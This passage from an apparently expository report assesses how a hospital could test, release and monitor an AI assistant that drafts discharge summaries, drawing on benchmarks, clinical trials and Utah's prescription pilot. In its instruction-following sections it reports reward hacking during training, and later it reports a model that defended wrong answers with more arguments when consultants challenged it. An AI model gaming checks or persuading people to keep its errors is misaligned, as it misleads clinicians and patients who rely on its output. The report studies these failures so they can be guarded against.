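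The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so it does not account for the added danger when a constraint turns a formatting error into a wrong number. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write "89,000" when the schema forbids commas. With the comma blocked, the model might add an extra zero in its place and write "890000". The proof counts both outputs as errors, because software could not have read "89,000" anyway, but a number ten times too large is harder to notice than a record that software cannot read.

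Ray's result is harder to reconcile with the proof. All the unconstrained calendar entries were valid, so blocking only invalid tokens should have changed few of them. The prompts may have differed, or the software may have blocked harmless variations in spacing or field order. The hospital needs to test the complete system it will use, because a proof about ideal masking doesn't cover these details.

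Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from requesting a format rather than enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost nothing from the request, and some of their scores rose. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) objects that such tests may be too easy for strong models. In that paper's test, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on problems from a difficult mathematics competition.

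In *The Format Tax*, models recovered most of the loss when they answered in ordinary text first and then converted the answer to the required format. The hospital's model could first work out which of two conflicting medicines lists is current, then fill in the record. The hospital's tests should also cover the conversion, because the model could change a dose during that step.

### Checks outside the model

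Ordinary code can compare a finished draft with other data and block its release if they disagree. For example, if the hospital's record stores diagnoses, medicines, allergies and appointments in separate fields, a program could check most of the earlier pneumonia draft against those fields.

| Statement or omission in the draft | What the program compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Diagnoses | Passes |
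| Doxycycline | Medicines | Passes |
| Takes apixaban | Medicines | Passes |
| Apixaban dose of 2.5 mg | Dose in the medicines field | Blocked: the field contains 5 mg |
| Asthma | Diagnoses | Blocked: no entry |
| X-ray in six weeks | Appointments | Passes |
| Apixaban is for atrial fibrillation | No field links the two | A person must check |
| The patient recovered | No field records this | A person must check |
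| No mention of the penicillin allergy | Allergies | Blocked: entry missing from the draft |

The program can check six of the eight claims and also finds the omitted allergy, which constrained decoding would miss unless the schema required it. But the program relies entirely on the record's fields, so it would approve the metoprolol dose that someone had typed wrongly into the record, and it could do little for the 100 patients a month with scanned paper records. It also has to extract the claims from the draft. If a second language model does that, the check is no longer certain, so it is safer to have the assistant fill in a structured record, check that, and print the medicines section from it.

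The errors a check can catch also depend on its reference data. A database of safe dose ranges would catch 50 mg of apixaban but accept both 2.5 mg and 5 mg. Looking up a citation can show that a paper exists, but most of the failing claims in the *HalluHard* tests with web search cited real works.

When a check fails, the software can return the error to the model for correction. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes such a system for clinical records. A program checks the fields, codes, ranges and safety flags, and the model gets up to three attempts at repair. The paper proposes human review for records that still fail. But if the error message reports only that a dose is out of range, the model can pass the check with any dose inside the range. The message should identify the entry in the record, and someone at the hospital should inspect repaired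 drafts as well as failed ones.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a job such checks can cover by classifying each rule for three AI agents according to whether code could enforce it.

| Agent | Rules that code could enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
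| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Simple methods, such as checking a request before carrying it out or asking the user to confirm, were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. The medical figure is the most relevant to the hospital but also the least certain, because language models wrote those rules. It is also a share of rules rather than errors, so a single unenforceable rule, such as the ban on unsupported statements, could account for most of the dangerous mistakes.

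The rules that a program could not enforce covered how the agent should speak, what order it should work in, when it should use common sense, and the requirement not to make things up. Some become enforceable when rewritten. For example, "mention any relevant allergy" requires judgement, but it can be rewritten as "list every entry in the allergy field", which a program can enforce. This makes some summaries longer than they need to be, but that is a minor drawback.

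*Formal proof* gives the strongest assurance, but only for requirements that someone can state in mathematical terms. For example, let $A(r)$ be the set of allergies in the record's allergy field and $A(s)$ the set that the summary lists. The requirement is that for every record $r$ and summary $s$,

$$\text{released}(r, s) \;\Rightarrow\; A(r) \subseteq A(s)$$

Engineers could prove that the release program satisfies the formula for every possible input. Testing it on drafts can't establish this, however many are used. The proof is about the short program that decides on release, so it stays valid when the supplier replaces the model. It doesn't cover an allergy recorded only in a doctor's note, because the formula doesn't include notes.

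### Following instructions

The hospital has to rely on instructions for everything that code cannot enforce. IFEval, the standard test for many years, has 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check. Models now score so highly on it that it no longer separates them well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which has 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Both models are old now, but the gap between scores on the two tests is a reason not to rely on a supplier's score for familiar instructions.

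*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more natural requests. Experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a list of criteria for each, and a response passed only if it met every criterion. GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9%. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the criteria are independent.

| Where the instructions appear | Average number of criteria | GPT-5 met all of them | Implied rate for each |
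|---|---|---|---|
| In a single request | 7.4 | 86.9% | 98% |
| Earlier in the conversation | 6.1 | 73.9% | 95% |
| In standing instructions from the operator | 9.8 | 72.8% | 97% |

The experts kept only requests on which another model had failed, so everyday requests are probably easier. An automated grader also judged the answers. Even so, the results fit a simple calculation. If a model follows each of $k$ independent instructions with probability $p$, it follows all of them with probability $p^k$.

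| Number of instructions | 97% each | 99% each | 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 40% | 74% | 97.0% |

If the model follows each of ten instructions 97% of the time, about 525 of the hospital's 2,000 drafts a month would break at least one. If the failures cluster in the same drafts, the number is smaller, but it cannot fall below 60. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as a summary 20 words too long. But if breaking any of the ten could cause serious harm, the model would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time to meet the limit of 1 draft in 200.

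The calculation also assumes that adding an instruction doesn't make the others harder to follow. Hong and colleagues note that models struggle when a prompt contains too many instructions, and suggest removing those that code already enforces. The hospital could drop the instructions for the medicines table, the word limit and the list of allergies if other software handles them.

Public tests also leave out some of the instructions a hospital needs. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with instructions about content and instructions that apply to only one part of the text, such as "Use plain language in the section for the patient, but medical terms in the section for the family doctor". A model could do well on IFBench and still use the wrong language in one of these sections.

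### When instructions conflict

Suppose the hospital limits summaries to 300 words and also requires them to list every medicine with its dose. For a patient with 20 medicines, the assistant may be unable to meet both requirements. Omitting a medicine to stay within the limit could be a severe error, while exceeding the limit is a minor one.

Suppliers generally train models to put the operator's standing instructions above a user's request. That settles a conflict between the hospital's rules and one doctor's request for a shorter summary, but not one between two of the hospital's own rules. *AdvancedIF* tests whether models follow standing instructions, but not which of two incompatible instructions they choose.

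Training models to follow restrictions on their output can lower the quality of their answers. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models for following instructions that a program could check, and removed contradictory combinations from the training data. This raised one small model's IFBench score from 28.9% to 45.9%, but the trained models tended to put the restriction ahead of the task. A user who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice may get a poor recipe that obeys the rule. When the team trained an earlier version of the same model, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

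*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) introduces CALIF, a training method meant to correct this. On IFBench requests, the judge preferred CALIF's answer in 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and the earlier method's in 222. Models can therefore probably learn a better balance, but the hospital should still write its priorities into the prompt. For example, it can instruct the assistant to exceed the word limit rather than omit a medicine, then test that instruction on patients with very long medicine lists.

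### Steering internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model writes. To make a model more cautious, a researcher could run it on many pairs of texts, one cautious and one confident, and average the activations of each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

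$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{cautious}} - \bar{h}_{\text{confident}}$$

The software then adds a multiple of this direction to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ has a stronger effect, and a negative value pushes the model towards confidence. Researchers can also find directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They look for a feature that responds to the quality they want and strengthen or weaken it.

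*AxBench* (2025) compared these methods with simpler ones on two small Google models. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The test rates each answer from 0 to 2 for showing the desired concept, for following the request and for fluency, and combines the ratings with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

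The score is zero if any rating is zero. This accounts for the main side effect of steering, which is that a strong push can fill an answer with the concept but also make the model ignore the question or repeat itself. A direction can also capture features other than the one it is named for. If the cautious texts were longer than the confident ones, steering towards caution may also make summaries longer.

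*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the verdict on sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. It used *AxBench*'s ratings and a model from the same family, so the difference in results may depend on how researchers choose and label the features. Neither result makes steering suitable for exact requirements. In the experiments on three levels of control described earlier, steering lost most of its effect when the task required particular words, but written instructions did not.

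Like internal probes, steering is practical only for a hospital that runs its own model. It might help give the output a slightly more cautious tone throughout. But it applies to the whole text unless someone adds a way to switch it on and off, so steering towards caution could make the assistant hedge about a dose that is clear in the record.

### Surrounding software or training?

Hong and colleagues argue that companies should build control into the surrounding software wherever they can. In their customer-service test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, but a company that cannot tolerate a single database leak needs to make one impossible. Checks in code eliminated a large class of violations without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. The agents often did better, perhaps because a refused action prompted them to try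 a permitted one.

One argument for training is that code could not enforce 40% of the medical rules. Software rules cover only the failures that someone anticipated, and they can block a correct but unusual decision, such as a specialist's deliberate choice of a high dose. A model also has to be good enough to find another solution after a check stops it. The results on format also support training, since some newer models can write in a required format with almost no loss of accuracy, which tighter enforcement alone would not achieve.

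The two views are strongest for different requirements, so they conflict less than they seem to. The hospital should use code for allergies, doses and dates, and send unusual doses to a pharmacist instead of rejecting them. It has to rely on training and instructions for clear prose and for how firmly the assistant states a diagnosis, and then measure how often the assistant gets these wrong.

The hospital should not assume that adding checks will reduce the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose ten drafts a month contain a severe error and reviewers catch 80% of them, so the hospital releases an average of two. Six of the ten have the wrong dose or a missing allergy, and the program catches all six. If reviewers still catch 80% of the other four, the average falls to 0.8. But, as with a second copy of the model, there is no gain if the program catches only errors that the reviewers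 would have caught anyway.

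## Deciding on release, human review and monitoring

Software checks and reviewers may catch the same errors, so the hospital has to test them together with the assistant as one system before release. It also needs to set the order of the steps in the decision, and the rule for each step, before it sees any results.

### From a test result to permission

The hospital first compares the upper confidence limit on the error rate, rather than the measured rate itself, with its requirement of at most 1 in 200. Suppose clinicians decide in advance to allow up to three severe errors, then grade 1,550 drafts and find two. The measured rate is 1 in 775 and the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 246, which meets the requirement.

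The hospital then decides what the system may do alone.

| Work | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy medicines and allergies from the record | A program does this alone | It cannot change or omit an entry |
| Draft the rest, for patients with electronic records | The assistant drafts and a clinician reviews every draft | The drafts met the limit of 1 in 200 |
| Draft summaries for patients with scanned records | A doctor writes them | Too few cases to test the assistant |
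| Send a summary without review | Not permitted | The test did not show a rate of 1 in 1,000 |

The hospital next tests its reviewers by planting 150 severe errors in drafts, in the same mix of false claims and omissions that the assistant produces, and having clinicians review the drafts at their normal pace. If they miss 30, the miss rate is 20%, as the error budget assumed, but its upper limit is about 26%. Multiplying that limit by 1 in 246 gives slightly more than 1 released summary in 1,000 with a severe error, so the system narrowly fails. If they miss 60 of 300 planted errors, the upper limit falls to about 24% and the system narrowly passes. The hospital should therefore plan for the larger test from the start.

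The assistant could then be released in stages. At first it could draft summaries that nobody sends, while doctors write their own. Two wards with about 200 discharges a month could then use the drafts, with two reviewers checking each one. After that, the assistant could draft summaries for all patients with electronic records, with one reviewer per draft. At the permitted rate, the two wards would produce about one draft a month with a severe error, so a month without one would be weak evidence about the rate. The two-ward stage is more useful for finding problems that no test covered, such as drafts that arrive after the patient has left.

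Before the first stage, the hospital should also write down what will halt the release and who can order the halt. Switching off the assistant could mean finding more than 300 hours of doctors' time a month, and a hospital that has already given those hours to other work will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose an automated checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 for severe errors. If a share $\theta$ of drafts contains one, the share of its alarms that are real is

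$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \theta}{\text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)}$$

At an error rate of 0.5%, this is 0.004 divided by 0.03385, or about 12%. In the following table, the checker stays the same and only the error rate changes.

| Drafts with a severe error | Real alarms a month | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 54 | 75% |
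| 1% | 16 | 59 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 60 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 60 | 3% |

An alarm that is correct 12% of the time is still useful, because a flagged draft is 24 times as likely as an average one to contain a severe error. Checking 60 false alarms a month is manageable, but clinicians who find no severe error in seven out of eight flagged drafts may start dismissing the alarms. The checker would need a specificity of 99.6% for half its alarms to be correct.

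The checker also can't replace full review. Each month it misses two of the ten flawed drafts, and if reviewers miss 20% of the eight it flags, the hospital releases about 3.6 severe errors, above its limit of two.

People have a similar problem with rare errors. If ten clinicians share the 2,000 drafts, each reads 200 a month and encounters about one severe error. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reading a summary is a different task, but if reviewers' misses rose from 20% to 30%, the hospital would release three severe errors a month.

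Improving the assistant can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Airport security services counter this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the hospital could plant an error in 1 draft in 50. Software would have to remove every planted error before release. Because planted errors would keep reviewers more alert than the assistant's rare errors alone, the hospital could not assume that the measured catch rate would still apply if it stopped planting them.

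### How people perform with a model

The strongest evidence that a model can help clinicians in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one came with advice, and a red one came with a warning that the clinician had to read before continuing.

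Independent physicians who rated the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' health did not measurably improve. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several researchers worked at Penda or at OpenAI, which made the model.

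The design of the tool mattered as well as the model. Clinicians had to click a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The team also had to relax the rules for red warnings, because clinicians began to ignore the tool when it showed too many.

The hospital should not expect the same benefit, because errors at Penda were common. Korom and colleagues report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Given the 13% reduction, this implies that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool. At that rate, about 97% of the alarms from the hospital's hypothetical checker would be real. Penda also used the model to check clinicians' decisions, whereas the hospital uses clinicians to check a model's writing.

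An Oxford trial shows that a model's score when tested alone can poorly predict the results people get when they use it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they would normally use. Many users left out important symptoms or did not take up the model's correct suggestions.

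The models date from 2024, and the hospital's reviewers have medical training and the full record, so its losses should be smaller. But patients and family doctors also read the summaries, and a correct sentence about stopping apixaban doesn't help a patient who misunderstands it.

Training in AI does not remove the tendency to accept a machine's mistakes, known as *automation bias*. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the whole loss came from those three cases, the average score on them fell by about 23 points. The trial was small, and half its cases contained errors, a far higher rate than in the hospital's drafts. Reviewers who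 have seen hundreds of correct drafts may be even less suspicious.

Questioning the model is a poor way to check its answers. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo et al., 2025) studied management consultants who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. When consultants checked its claims, pointed out faults or disagreed, the model often gave more arguments and data for its original answer instead of correcting it. Newer models may behave differently. Even so, a clinician who doubts a dose should check the patient's record rather than ask the assistant to explain, because the explanation would come from the same model that suggested the dose.

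### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has allowed the company Doctronic to test an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system verifies the patient's identity, checks pharmacy records, asks medical questions, and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

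The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews every renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy, and in the third, physicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. Under the state's version of that phase, a physician would eventually see every error, though perhaps after the patient had taken the drug, whereas a 10% sample would leave 90% of renewals unreviewed.

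Accounts also differ on how many cases physicians review first. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the number as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) as the first 250 patients. Even with no serious errors, 250 cases would only show that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 83. If the 250 cases were for the whole pilot, which covers about 190 drugs, there would be fewer than two per drug on average.

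In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The figures below are the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare, converted to counts per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Only a second physician agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 2 |
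| Passed the request to a physician | The physician agreed | 19 |
| Passed the request to a physician | The physician found this overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two agreed with 97%. The second figure treats disagreement as leniently as possible, because one physician's approval is enough. Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care visits rather than renewals.

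None of these figures is an error rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had not asked about. They may also have accepted its recommendations too readily. But a physician who asks for another laboratory test has not necessarily found a dangerous mistake. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size, which a reader would need to calculate an upper limit.

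In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

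Another dispute concerns what information the AI has. A pharmacy record lists the medicines a patient has collected, but not the laboratory results or the discharge summary that explains why a hospital stopped one. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without the full record too, and that requiring it would exclude many patients who have no regular doctor. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it. But it concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

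The same memorandum proposes stricter rules for riskier drugs. For apixaban, the system would ask about bleeding and planned procedures before each refill, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients would also need a visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results after that. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, would come off the list. The hospital can likewise give the assistant less freedom where a mistake would do more harm.

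Who pays for a mistake remains unsettled. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But its terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice provision and lifting the cap for renewals. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello explains that courts have not yet decided whether a company in this position has the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

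About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase and the state had begun an independent review. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the pilot but removed two drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that outside evaluators are now involved.

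One of the new pilots, from Nolla Health, prescribes eight creams and gels for acne. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The next 400 patients' prescriptions are reviewed weekly after they go out, and then at least 10% are reviewed once a month. A hundred cases without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors is below 3%. That may be acceptable for a cream whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for apixaban. Nolla also met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

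### When nobody opens the source

Invented citations are among the easiest errors to catch, because a reader only has to look them up, yet they still get past professionals responsible for checking them. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. An earlier copy listed 1,398 cases. Vaquill, a legal software company, found 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

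The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed and includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. Part of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more carefully.

The output of specialist legal software still needs to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that search for sources hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. It also describes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The accuracy requirement is harder to meet, as the *HalluHard* tests showed.

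In 2025, Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report worth about A$440,000, after an academic found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system. Invented references have also appeared in published biomedical papers, although peer reviewers and editors could have looked them up.

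The volunteers in the search experiment looked but missed tools, whereas in many of the citation cases nobody seems to have opened the source at all. Because a signature does not prove that anyone checked, the hospital could have its software show each dose next to the entry in the record and log whether the reviewer opened the original document. Reviewers can also come to open the document out of habit, so the log can identify reviews that did not happen, but only planted errors can measure how well the others went.

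### Monitoring and withdrawal

After release, the hospital needs several sources of evidence, because each one misses something. Incident reports cover every patient but include only errors that someone notices. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report harmful outcomes it becomes aware of. Those reports will omit patients who never connect their bleeding with a prescription renewal. The draft partly compensates by also requiring a random selection of cases and monthly figures on how well Doctronic's decisions match those of physicians.

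Random expert audits can find errors that nobody reported, especially omissions. Suppose the limit is 1 released summary in 1,000 with a severe error, and clinicians grade 300 randomly chosen summaries a month against the full records. At that rate, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one severe error in a month. The chance rises to only 45% if the error rate doubles, but to 95% if it increases tenfold. The audits are therefore likely to reveal a large deterioration quickly but will often miss a small one.

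Errors that reviewers catch before release give an earlier warning because there are more of them. The hospital would use the following rules to decide when to pause the assistant. The probabilities assume that errors are independent, and the second row also assumes that someone eventually notices every released error.

| What the hospital counts each month | Expected at the limit | Pause at | Chance of a needless pause | Chance of a pause if drafts have twice as many errors |
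|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors caught in review | 8 | 16 | About 1% | 53% |
| Severe errors found after release | 2 | 6 | About 2% | 21% |

The number of errors caught can fall because reviewers have become less careful. If they catch 60% of severe errors instead of 80%, the monthly count drops from eight to six, while the number of errors released doubles from two to four. The hospital can detect this by planting errors for reviewers to find. If it plants 40 a month, it could pause when reviewers miss 14 or more. That would happen by chance in about one month in 50 if reviewers still caught 80%, but in about four months out of five if they caught only 60%.

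Any change to the model or the prompt calls for new tests, so the contract should require notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. To catch unannounced changes, staff could run the same 50 old records through the assistant each week and compare the drafts with earlier ones. This would not measure the error rate, but staff could ask the supplier about any sudden difference. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier extends a tool after its adoption without the original level of scrutiny. The hospital might, for example, start using the assistant for referral letters because it had done well on discharge summaries.

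During a pause, doctors write the summaries while the hospital looks for the cause. The hospital should withdraw the assistant if the cause remains unknown, if the repaired version fails the original test, or if a new test shows that the assistant can't meet the limit of 1 released summary in 1,000. If the hospital finds one fault that has put the same severe error into several patients' summaries, it should switch the assistant off without waiting for a monthly count. It then has to trace every summary the faulty version helped write and contact the patients, so it must record which version drafted each summary.
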